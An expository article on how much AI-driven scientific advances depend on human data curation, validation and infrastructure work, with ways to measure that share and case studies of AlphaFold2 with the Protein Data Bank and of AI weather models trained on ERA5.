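# How much of AI-driven scientific progress depends on human curation and integration work

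## The human work behind an AI discovery and ways to measure its share

AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, propose materials and drug targets, and prove theorems. People did much of the work behind these results. They gathered and cleaned the data, ran the instruments, built tests to separate good output from bad, fitted the software into laboratories and decided what the results meant. Researchers disagree about how much of each advance to credit to this human work, partly because they measure it in different ways.

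Forecasts of how fast science will go depend on how much of the work people still do. If AI did all of it, a model that ran ten times faster would bring results roughly ten times faster. If people still do a large part at the old speed, the gain is smaller, sometimes much smaller. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) supposes that machines do nearly every research task that needs only a computer better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben argues that science would still be held back by the need to choose what to study, get access to the physical world, work out which claims the evidence supports, and have an institution that can answer for the decisions.

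### From a question to an accepted result

DeBardeleben gives the invented but realistic example of a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. Teams of agents (AI systems that are given a goal and tools, then plan and carry out several steps by themselves) generate 10,000 candidate compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The program picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

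Before any of the software runs, someone has decided that a material is worth the money and specified what it must withstand. Channing and Ghosh argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) that the AI systems of that year searched well within a well-defined problem but could not tell which problems mattered.

The simulations use measurements from earlier laboratories, and the two finalists need new ones. Both depend on experimental infrastructure, meaning the instruments, laboratories, sensors, simulators and staff that produce data and test predictions. Before a measurement is made, technicians may have to prepare the specimen and a safety review may be required. The reading is of little use unless somebody recorded the state of the instrument. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of physical work in research, did not see reasoning as separable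 from these conditions. They wanted tools that would monitor experiments as they ran and catch human lapses, because a mistake could waste weeks of labour.

Raw measurements are rarely ready for use in a model. Curation is the work of selecting, checking, standardising and annotating data so that others can reuse them, for example to train a model. It can be very slow. Channing and Ghosh describe an effort to harmonise nine files from the Cancer Imaging Archive, a public collection of medical scans. The work took 329.5 hours over six months and found only 41 data fields shared by three or more of the files.

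Developers also need a benchmark to aim for, and people usually build that too. In protein research, it came from CASP, a contest that began in 1994. Its organisers collect predicted structures before laboratories release the measured ones.

Integration work means fitting an AI system into real research by framing the problem, connecting data and tools, fixing failures and passing results to the next step. Much of it is finding out what people at the previous step took for granted. Channing and Ghosh note that experimental data have often been through undocumented normalisation and quality checks, and that machine-learning researchers have to reconstruct those steps or risk training a model on quirks of the equipment.

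The cost of validation, which is testing whether a proposed result is true by experiment, measurement or proof checking, varies widely. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses both ends of the range. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof step by step if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. In medicine, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. The paper also reports that hypotheses from AI systems often look novel on paper but fail when someone carries them out, so expensive tests are still needed even when ideas are easy to generate.

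The last step is to interpret the result by deciding what it means, whether it is new and whether it matters. In the materials search, someone must relate the two measurements to calibration records and to the simulations' assumptions before calling either composition a success.

Choosing and checking involve reasoning, so better agents should reduce the work these later steps take, along with everything else. DeBardeleben partly accepts this objection to treating the steps as fixed, but argues that the remaining limit lies in things inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk. Only some of this is strictly human work. A robot could load a furnace, for example, but the heating would still take hours.

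### Work done once and work done for every result

Every later project can reuse an archive, but each candidate needs its own bench test. Suppose curators spend 10,000 working days on an archive and each bench test takes five days. Over the first 1,000 results, curation averages ten days per result, twice as long as the test. Over 100,000 results, it averages a tenth of a day per result, while the test still takes five days.

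Repeated work is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues expect that as hypotheses become almost effortless to produce, automation will only move the backlog to the laboratory unless testing capacity also grows.

Work can move from one category to the other. Channing and Ghosh say that each new research initiative has to repeat the cancer-imaging effort, which looks like a one-time job, because there is no shared format. Secrecy can also cause repeated work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that companies keep many failed experiments to themselves, so an agent that reasons only from public data may propose them again. Conversely, programmers and mathematicians built Lean once, and it now does checking that referees would otherwise do for every proof. Automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments that software has chosen, do something similar for parts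 of chemistry and biology. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where researchers can standardise the specimens, protocols and instruments, and less in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities.

### Four measures

Someone who says human work made up most of an advance, or hardly any of it, could be using any of four measures.

Cost share is the fraction of the total money spent on an advance that went to a given input. It is useful to a funder planning a similar project, but it depends on which spending the analyst counts. Thousands of laboratories may have paid for the measurements in an archive, for their own reasons, decades before anyone trained a model on them. Data will dominate the cost if the analyst includes all that spending, but may count as free if the analyst includes only what the AI developers paid. Cost share also does not measure importance, since a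 cheap input can be essential to the project.

Time share is the fraction of the time from question to accepted result that a given step takes, so it shows where the delays are. Published figures often measure something else. Channing and Ghosh cite a 2020 survey in which data scientists spent about 45% of their time preparing data. Norori, Albornoz and McBride (2025), in *Data and AI for science*, a paper for the International Science Council, repeat a figure of up to 80% from a 2018 report. Both figures count working hours in one occupation, not the weeks a discovery took. A step's time share can also change when the step itself hasn't. If analysis takes eight weeks and a bench test two, the test has a 20% share. If the analysis becomes ten times faster, the test still takes two weeks but its share rises to 71%.

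The removal test, which machine-learning researchers call leave-one-out, measures an input by how much of the result would be lost without it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, write the value of data source *i* as V(D) − V(D − {i}), where V(D) is the performance of a model trained on the whole dataset D and V(D − {i}) is its performance when trained without source *i*. This is the natural way to ask whether an advance could have happened without some piece of human work, but the scores are misleading when inputs duplicate one another. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) demonstrates this on a small artificial dataset in which every cluster of points but one has several members. Dropping any single point from a crowded cluster leaves the model's decisions unchanged, so only the point that sits alone gets a score above zero. Two archives with the same contents would likewise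 each score zero, even though losing both could ruin the result.

The marginal test measures an input by how much the result changes when there is slightly more or less of it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. An extra pilot is then nearly useless by the marginal test, even though pilots are indispensable by the removal test, and both results are correct. The marginal test is limited because it holds only near the present mix of inputs, so the effect of a small change may not indicate the effect of a large one.

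### Why "the share" has no single value

In a hypothetical field with two inputs, curated data and an AI model, the model alone yields 0 discoveries because it has nothing to learn from. People studying the data without the model can make 2 discoveries, while the data and model together yield 10.

Removing the data eliminates all 10 discoveries, a loss of 100%, while removing the model eliminates 8 of them, a loss of 80%. The losses sum to 180% because eight of the discoveries need both inputs, so the removal test counts them twice. A data curator can therefore truthfully credit the data with all of the field's discoveries, even though a model developer can truthfully credit the model with four-fifths of them.

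In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide joint gains like these. Each input's share is the average amount it adds to the total, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

| Order | Data add | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then model | 2 | 8 |
| Model first, then data | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

This method gives 6 to the data and 4 to the model. It is the only one that meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the total, here 10; interchangeable inputs receive equal shares; an input that never adds anything receives nothing; and an input's share for two tasks combined is the sum of its shares for each. Ghorbani and Zou adopted it for training data because leave-one-out fails their conditions for a fair valuation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest methods of this kind for pricing scientific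 data, but warn that most of them take a great deal of computing.

Even so, the 60% figure depends on choices made in the calculation, unlike the size of the data. In effect, the method credits the data with the two discoveries they yield alone and splits the other eight evenly between the data and the model as a rule of fairness. The figure also depends on how the inputs are listed. If "data" is divided into measurement and curation, and each is useless without the other, the same 10 discoveries divide into about 3.7 for measurement, 3.7 for curation and 2.7 for the model. The combined share of the two data inputs rises from 60% to 73%, although the amount of work is unchanged.

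Philosophers and biologists have met this difficulty in the debate over nature and nurture. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), compares two cases. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006), it is widely accepted that crediting one of two entangled causes makes no sense in a single case, although one of them may account for more of the variation across a population. Similarly, one could compare many research projects to see whether the successful ones differed more in their data or in their models. Lewontin's warning applies there too, because the result depends on which projects are in the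 sample. If every laboratory used the same model, the model would explain none of the differences between them, even if they all relied on it heavily.

### Which measure a forecast needs

Of the four measures, the marginal test is the most relevant to forecasts, because a forecaster wants to know what happens when one input, the supply of machine reasoning, grows much faster than the rest. Cost shares, time shares and Shapley values describe an advance given the proportions of its inputs at the time, so they do not predict the effect of changing those proportions. Lewontin made the same point about heritability, arguing that even if all the variation in a trait is genetic in today's population, a simple change in the environment may change the trait completely.

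Suppose the agents in the materials search produce ten million candidates instead of 10,000. The instrument schedule still has room for only two. The extra reasoning helps only to the extent that it picks a better two, which may be a large gain but is nowhere near a thousandfold one. DeBardeleben therefore calls model throughput a poor measure of scientific capacity. A laboratory could run agents for millions of hours and make little progress if its experiments and reviewers cannot keep up with the output.

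The marginal return to AI can be high where a problem needs no laboratory work. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest possible network under two numerical limits, and a computer can search for candidates and check them. A public table of the best known answers has 126 entries. Its log lists 192 replaced records between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of those entries. DeBardeleben links the timing to the arrival of AI-assisted systems but cautions that older reporting was incomplete and that the count does not prove what caused the rise in new records.

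The length of a forecast also matters. Amodei expects scarce inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but to matter less as it is used to work around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. Amodei cites the history of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes at will, which suggests that they lacked insight rather than equipment. This example doesn't establish how common such delays are. Still, a marginal test that shows a low return to extra reasoning this year may show a higher one in ten years.

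### Credit for data work

Many researchers hold that data and infrastructure work gets too little recognition, whatever its share. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had met at least one "data cascade", a chain of failures that began with a fault in the data. For instance, developers had trained one type of system for detecting eye disease on clean images, and it failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. The interviewees worked mostly on applications such as health care and road safety, so the 92% figure does not apply directly to scientific discovery. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues attribute the cascades to a habit of prizing new models and treating data work as routine.

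Channing and Ghosh argue that headlines about an "AI scientist" hide the curation, validation and infrastructure behind a result, and that hiring and tenure committees undervalue the people who do that work. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) records a statisticians' town hall where panellists called curation and annotation foundational and wanted institutions to value good data resources alongside new methods. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella goes further in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, arguing that models learn only from a digital world that people have built for them, and that science draws its authority from human debate and shared standards. The first claim is harder to maintain for an agent that receives new readings from an automated laboratory, even though people built the laboratory. The second is about what makes a result count as knowledge,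 and it could be true however fast results arrive.

One can argue that past curation deserves credit, perhaps most of it, for an AI discovery but does not slow the next result. The work behind an existing archive is already done, so the next user downloads the files in the same few minutes whether the archive took ten years or fifty to build.

The reply holds for archives that someone still maintains, but not for fields that have yet to build one. Channing and Ghosh observe that the benefits of AI have so far been concentrated in fields with strong data infrastructure and well-coordinated communities. Recognition therefore does affect the speed of progress, because scientists who expect no reward for curating data have less reason to build the next archive.

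## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists use it to explain diseases and design drugs. AlphaFold2, which the AI company DeepMind entered in a 2020 prediction contest, works out the shape from the order of the amino acids. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold2's dependence on human work is unusually well documented, because the Protein Data Bank, which supplied its training data, has published the archive's costs, and other researchers have retrained the network with most of that data removed.

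### How AlphaFold2 uses its data

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists the network's inputs as the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where any exist, measured structures of similar proteins. The alignment usually carries the most information. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, because otherwise the protein loses its shape. The two positions therefore tend to evolve together, a pattern called coevolution, so an alignment of many related sequences shows which positions are probably close to each other.

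The first part of the network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table of every pair of positions in the chain. The entries in the table must be geometrically consistent. For example, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the developers designed the network to update each pair using the triangles it belongs to. The second part turns the table into coordinates for the atoms. The network then repeats the process several times, starting from its previous answer, and gives every position a confidence score between 0 and 100.

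DeepMind trained AlphaFold to reproduce protein structures that laboratories had already measured. The training set used structures that the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, had released by the end of April 2018. An early version of the network then predicted structures for about 356,000 further sequences. The final version drew three-quarters of its training examples from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB. The predictions also depended on laboratory measurements, because the early version had learned from measured structures.

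Jumper and colleagues built the alignments from several public sequence databases and a custom-made one, the Big Fantastic Database, which sorts 2.2 billion protein sequences into about 66 million families. Software sorted the sequences, but researchers had first collected samples from organisms, soil and the sea and sequenced the genetic material in them.

Human annotations also helped the developers understand their own model. *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*, a case study from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, quotes Jumper as saying the team had "no idea how to interpret" the long stretches of low confidence in many predictions. The team then consulted UniProt, a database of protein sequences whose curators had marked regions that have no fixed shape. Low confidence often indicated such a region, so a small amount of curation turned an apparent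 fault into useful information.

### From a protein sample to an archive entry

To measure a protein's structure, a team copies its gene, inserts the copy into cells that make the protein, and purifies the product. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the team then grows a crystal, fires X-rays at it and calculates the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. The detector records the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (how far along its cycle each wave is), so the team has to recover the phases another way, usually by starting from the known structure of a related protein. In cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystal, the team freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, combines hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map, and fits the atoms into it.

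Most attempts to determine a protein's structure by experiment fail. The economists Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that a single structure costs about $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. Even the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that specialised in solving structures in bulk from 2000 to 2017, deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, and spent about $66,000 to $138,000 on each deposited structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of such work, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

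The PDB opened in 1971, and depositing results was voluntary at first. In 1989 crystallographers published guidelines on deposition, and most journals eventually made deposition a condition of publication. Since 2008, anyone depositing a crystal structure has also had to supply the X-ray measurements, so that the archive can check the coordinates against them.

When researchers deposit a structure, software tests its geometry and chemistry and writes a validation report for the depositors, journal reviewers and later users. Specialists called biocurators compare the sequence with reference databases, standardise the names of atoms in any attached molecule, and note details such as disease-causing mutations. The file format also took years of work. The original format followed the 80-column layout of a punch card, which limited the number of atoms in a file. Crystallographers designed a replacement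 in the 1990s, and the archive adopted it as its master format in 2014.

*RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* (Biester, Zardecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60,000 structural biologists had contributed more than 250,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank by October 2026. The archive was releasing 400 to 500 new structures a week.

### The contest that tested it

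It is easy to build a model that reproduces structures already in the archive but fails on new ones, so the CASP contest tests models on newly solved structures. Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they are about to solve, the organisers release only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements once these arrive. In the 2024 round, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predicted structures for more than 150 targets (CASP, 2026).

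The CASP prediction contest depends on laboratories willing to hold back their results. They supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds and had to keep the data out of papers, preprints and the public archive until the predictors had finished.

In the 2020 round, the median AlphaFold2 prediction placed the protein's backbone an average of 0.96 ångströms from its measured position, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Some laboratories benefited immediately. One had tried for two years to solve a structure from its X-ray data, and solved it in an afternoon once it had a prediction to start from.

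The other teams could train on the same archive, and several also used the Big Fantastic Database, so the data can't explain much of AlphaFold2's lead over its rivals. That lead must come mostly from the network's design, the computing power behind it and the team's skill. By Lewontin's argument, though, the shared data could still have mattered a great deal.

### What the data cost

In 2023 the PDB held 214,070 structures. Replacing them would have cost an estimated $21 billion, or about $98,000 each. The archive's American data centre spent about $420 checking and annotating each new structure it received, less than 1% of the cost of determining even an inexpensive one. Storing a structure cost another $10 a year.

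At $420 per entry, curating the whole archive would cost about $90 million, or 0.4% of its replacement cost. By cost share, then, the human work behind AlphaFold2's structural data was almost entirely experimental. The $420 covers only the data centre's budget, not the time depositors spend preparing and correcting their files or the work of the expert committees that wrote the standards. These would have to cost many times as much as the data centre's work for curation to make up a large share of the total.

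Curation took little work partly because the Protein Data Bank set its rules early and applied them to every entry. The cancer-imaging files that Channing and Ghosh describe had no common format, so they took a long time to harmonise.

Training the network was cheaper still. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of AlphaFold2 that matched its accuracy after about 50,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). The protein researcher couteiral estimates in a 2026 essay, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, that this would cost about $80,000 at that year's cloud prices. Replacing the archive would cost about 260,000 times as much.

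This ratio greatly overstates how much AlphaFold2 owes to the archive, because biologists would have solved the structures for their own purposes even without DeepMind. The structures had many other uses. For instance, US regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs between 2010 and 2018, and the archive held structures for about 88% of their targets. Only part of the $21 billion can fairly be attributed to AlphaFold2, but there is no agreed way to decide which part.

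The figures also cover different things. AlphaFold2 trained on the 2018 archive, which held around 140,000 structures. The $80,000 covers one successful training run and excludes salaries, abandoned designs and the earlier AlphaFold, while the $21 billion excludes the sequence databases. Correcting for these differences would change the ratio a great deal, but the measurements would almost certainly still cost more.

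### Retraining with less data

To test how much of the archive the network needed, Ahdritz and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains from the roughly 132,000 in the training set and trained a fresh copy of OpenFold on each sample. They scored the copies on nearly 200 recently measured proteins using lDDT-Cα. This measure compares the distances between nearby amino acids in the predicted and measured structures, and gives 1 for a perfect match.

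A network trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the data, scored above 0.81, while one trained on all the data peaked at 0.83. With 1,000 chains the score reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, but the comparison is loose because the test proteins were different. Ahdritz and colleagues still conclude that the new design uses data about 100 times more efficiently, and that better designs can matter more than larger datasets.

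An extra structure of the usual kind was therefore worth very little to a network like this by the marginal test. Increasing the data 13-fold, from 10,000 chains to 132,000, raised the score by about 0.02. Replacing 10,000 structures at the average cost would take about $1 billion, a twentieth of the figure for the whole archive.

The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures in 1999, but those structures were less varied than a random sample of 10,000 from today's archive. A random sample today would include large complexes and membrane proteins that laboratories learned to measure only later. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole families of folds from the training data instead of random chains, the network did much worse. Good results from a random sample of 10,000 therefore do not show that biologists could have stopped at that number.

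| Training data in Ahdritz and colleagues | Chains (approximate) | lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Chains from 10% of fold families | 6,400 | 0.68 |
| Chains from 5% of fold families | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Proteins made mostly of helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Proteins made mostly of sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

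Helices and sheets are the two most common patterns into which a stretch of protein folds. The network did better when trained on 10,000 varied chains than on 21,100 chains of mostly one type, and 1,000 random chains were more useful than 2,000 from a few families. Still, a network trained on hardly any sheets could roughly place them, which suggests that it learned from short local patterns as well as from whole folds.

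The training runs were also short, covering only the early phase in which accuracy rises quickly. The fully trained OpenFold scored 0.91. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that networks trained so briefly do not learn the rarer structural patterns. The experiment cannot show whether a network trained on 10,000 chains would have kept pace with one trained on the full dataset until the end of training or fallen behind.

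Most importantly, Ahdritz and colleagues removed structures but kept the alignments. Alignments contain a lot of information about structure, and some earlier methods had used them to predict shapes without learning from any measured structures. The results therefore show that AlphaFold2 could have worked with far fewer structures as long as it had the sequence data, but not that it needed little human-made data overall.

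Jumper and colleagues ran the complementary test by removing sequence databases. They repeated the 2020 contest predictions without some of them and measured the change in GDT, a score out of 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points without the Big Fantastic Database and by 0.7 without MGnify, another large collection of sequences from environmental samples. It fell by 6.1 without either. Because the two databases overlap heavily, removing only one understates how much accuracy depends on the data they share.

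The fall of 6.1 points was an average. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and improved little once it had more than 100. Adding a sequence can therefore improve a prediction considerably when a protein has few known relatives, but makes almost no difference when it has thousands.

AlphaFold2's predictions can depend on whether particular structures were in its training set. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, and AlphaFold2 predicts both folds for some of them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested whether it infers the second fold or reproduces it from its training data. They used CFold, a network with the same design that other researchers had trained on fewer structures, to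 predict the structures of eight fold-switching proteins. For seven of these, CFold's training set contained one fold but not the other. CFold generated between 1,300 and 4,300 structures per protein but predicted only one of the seven missing folds accurately and with high confidence.

Schafer and Porter conclude that AlphaFold2's success with these proteins came largely from its training data. Another possibility is that CFold learned less about folding in general from its smaller training set, but they think this less likely because that set had more than 50,000 structures and OpenFold did well with 10,000. Retraining AlphaFold2 on everything except the missing folds would settle the question but need a lot of computing.

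### What laboratories did after the release

DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code in July 2021 with about 350,000 predicted structures, and a year later the public database covered more than 200 million proteins. Among other uses in the laboratory, protein designers could now check on a computer whether a proposed sequence would fold as intended, and discard many failures before making anything. According to couteiral, the success rate of designed proteins rose about tenfold within months. Designs that passed the computer check still needed laboratory tests.

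If predictions had simply replaced experiments, laboratories would have deposited fewer structures. Mohnen and Gans tested this with data on 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. AlphaFold2 made a prediction for nearly all of them, so there was no untouched group for comparison. Mohnen and Gans instead used each protein's coverage, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicted with a confidence score of at least 70. If the release affected experiments, deposits should have changed more for proteins with high coverage than for those with low coverage. In simplified form, their equation for the expected number of deposits per protein and year, E(Y), is:

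log E(Y) = protein effect + year effect + β × (after 2021) × coverage + controls

The protein effect accounts for lasting differences between proteins, such as how hard they are to crystallise, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. The controls let the change after 2021 vary with features such as protein length and earlier publications. The coefficient β measures the additional change associated with coverage. For total deposits it was about 0.342, so full coverage raised deposits by e^0.342 − 1, or 41%, compared with no coverage.

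Follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. They fell by an estimated 31%, but Mohnen and Gans treat this estimate with caution because a check using a false release date of 2016 also found a decline. Laboratories may already have been running out of easy targets.

The increases of 41% and 64% are for full coverage compared with none, and few proteins have close to no coverage. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage was 14% for all deposits and 21% for follow-ups. The method also assumes that, after controls, deposits for proteins with different coverage would have followed similar trends without AlphaFold2. Checks on the years before the release broadly support this assumption for total and follow-up deposits but cannot prove it.

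Mohnen and Gans attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. A good prediction makes a first measurement of a protein's basic shape less valuable, because much of the answer is already available. But it makes other experiments easier, such as finding out how the protein changes shape or holds a drug molecule, because the team can start from the predicted structure. Accordingly, deposits showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41%, and those including a biologically relevant attached molecule rose by 22%. First structures from a family of similar sequences fell by 49%, and entirely new folds fell by 62%.

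Later models will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit now, but a laboratory chooses its experiments mainly for their value to its own research. If it receives only a fraction of what a structure is worth to developers of later models, its reward falls short by the rest. Mohnen and Gans argue that this shortfall may be greatest for proteins unlike any that biologists have solved, since these could extend the range of later models. The OpenFold results give some reason to worry about this, because the variety of the training data mattered more for accuracy than the quantity.

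However, AlphaFold2's successors need to learn about new shapes and attached molecules, and the supply of data on both has grown. Mohnen and Gans do not estimate whether the change will make later models better or worse.

### Whether data limits progress now

There is little room left for more data to improve performance on AlphaFold2's original task. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) describes the prediction of single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, as "nearly solved", and reports that predictors missed none of the folds in the 2024 contest. Ahdritz and colleagues infer from their retraining of AlphaFold2 that the network is "hardly constrained by the size or diversity of the PDB", and that larger versions of it may be worth building. Hassabis has also said repeatedly that data is not the problem, according to couteiral.

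Recent results in antibody design support the same conclusion. The body produces antibodies by shuffling and mutating genes, so their sequences contain little of the coevolutionary signal that AlphaFold2 relies on. Yet by about 2025 four companies had reported models that designed working antibodies from scratch, with success rates ranging from just under to somewhat above 10%. couteiral suggests that networks like AlphaFold 3 have learned enough about which structures are stable to work without coevolution when the search is narrow. The search was narrow in most of these projects because they fixed the bulk of the antibody and had the model predict only a few loops.

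The case for a data shortage rests on harder problems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs and DNA. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 round, after large gains in 2020 and 2022. They describe predicting the structures of antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure. For RNA and DNA, deep learning methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was available. The PDB contained only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted them, about 1% of the number of protein chains in OpenFold's training set.

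Models can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. couteiral describes an experiment on CDK2, a protein with a pocket that holds the small molecule ATP. The experimenters replaced every amino acid in the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the parts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same position, even when bulky amino acids filled the pocket and the atoms collided. The models seem to have relied on similar structures they had memorized, much as Schafer and Porter found for fold-switching proteins.

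couteiral believes that the underlying difficulty is the dependence on coevolution. A drug molecule has no evolutionary relatives, so no alignment can show where it touches a protein, and a larger sequence database would not help. The way forward is either to give models a better grasp of physics or to measure the missing interactions on an industrial scale. On this view the archive is large enough for some purposes and far too small for others, which would account for most of the conflicting evidence. Another ordinary protein structure adds little, but a set of closely related drug molecules, each measured in the same protein, could add a lot.

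This is difficult to test with the newest models because their developers publish so little. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, reports that its IsoDDE model is roughly twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. The company has its own data and has hired many computational chemists. The gain could have come from the private data, which would mean data was a bottleneck for AlphaFold 3, or from a better design, which would mean the public archive contained useful information that AlphaFold 3 failed to extract. couteiral notes that nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

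CASP chose the targets for its 2026 round from the areas where models still struggle, with results due just before a conference that opened on 30 November. Several groups are trying to produce the missing data. OpenBind, a project at Britain's national synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, uses robots to soak protein crystals in candidate drug molecules. At full scale, it aims to measure about 2,000 protein–drug complexes a week, including how strongly each molecule binds. That would be four to five times as many structures as the whole PDB now releases. This rate is still a goal, and couteiral warns that research consortia often start with great momentum and fade when interest or grant money runs out.

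## Weather forecasting: learned models and the observing system they need

An AI weather model depends on human-built infrastructure because it learns from decades of past measurements and needs new ones for every forecast. It needs new ones because weather observations go out of date within hours, whereas anyone can reuse an archived protein structure for decades after a laboratory has measured it.

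Weather centres traditionally make a forecast in two stages. They first produce an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called the analysis. A supercomputer then applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how that state will change. The usual benchmark is the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It produces a single detailed forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of about 50 slightly different forecasts, ENS, which shows the range of possible outcomes. GraphCast and GenCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) replace the second stage with a neural network, but they still start from an analysis.

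### Learning from reconstructed weather

The networks learn mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1940. To make it, ECMWF ran one version of its physics model through the whole period and kept correcting it with the observations of the time. The model filled in the places and heights where there were no measurements. ERA5 therefore gives a complete state of the atmosphere for every hour, at 137 levels and on a grid with points about 31 km apart.

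GraphCast takes two of these states, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. During training, software compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the error. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, with each prediction becoming input for the next.

A network that learns to minimise its average error tends to blur its forecasts. If a storm could take either of two tracks, a smear between them scores better than a sharp storm in the wrong place. GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS avoid this by using random noise to generate many different forecasts. Developers usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For forecasts x₁, x₂ and so on, and an outcome y, it is:

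CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. The second rewards spread among them, so that an ensemble does not gain by understating uncertainty. Lower scores are better. ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS ensemble to minimise this score on ERA5 data for 1979–2017 and its own operational analyses for 2016–2023, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

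### Estimating the present state

The analysis requires more than observations, because weather stations are sparse over oceans and deserts, and satellites detect radiation rather than temperature or humidity. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining new observations with the background, a short-range forecast made a few hours earlier.

Suppose the background gives 10 °C at some place, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its typical error. The thermometer then counts four times as much as the background, and the analysis is (10 + 4 × 13) / 5 = 12.4 °C.

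ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for millions of values at once. It searches for a starting state close to the background from which the physics model, run over several hours, also fits the observations. A temperature reading can then correct the wind somewhere else, because the model's equations connect the two. The search takes many runs of the model. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports, from ECMWF's own breakdown of its operations, that assimilation uses about 40% of the computing.

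ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* (2026). *Behind every forecast* (2026), by ECMWF scientists, reports that a problem such as an ageing sensor or radio interference affects the quality of the observations every week and sometimes every day. Software flags readings that differ too much from the background. Staff then have to decide quickly whether to keep using the instrument and whether they can correct the fault.

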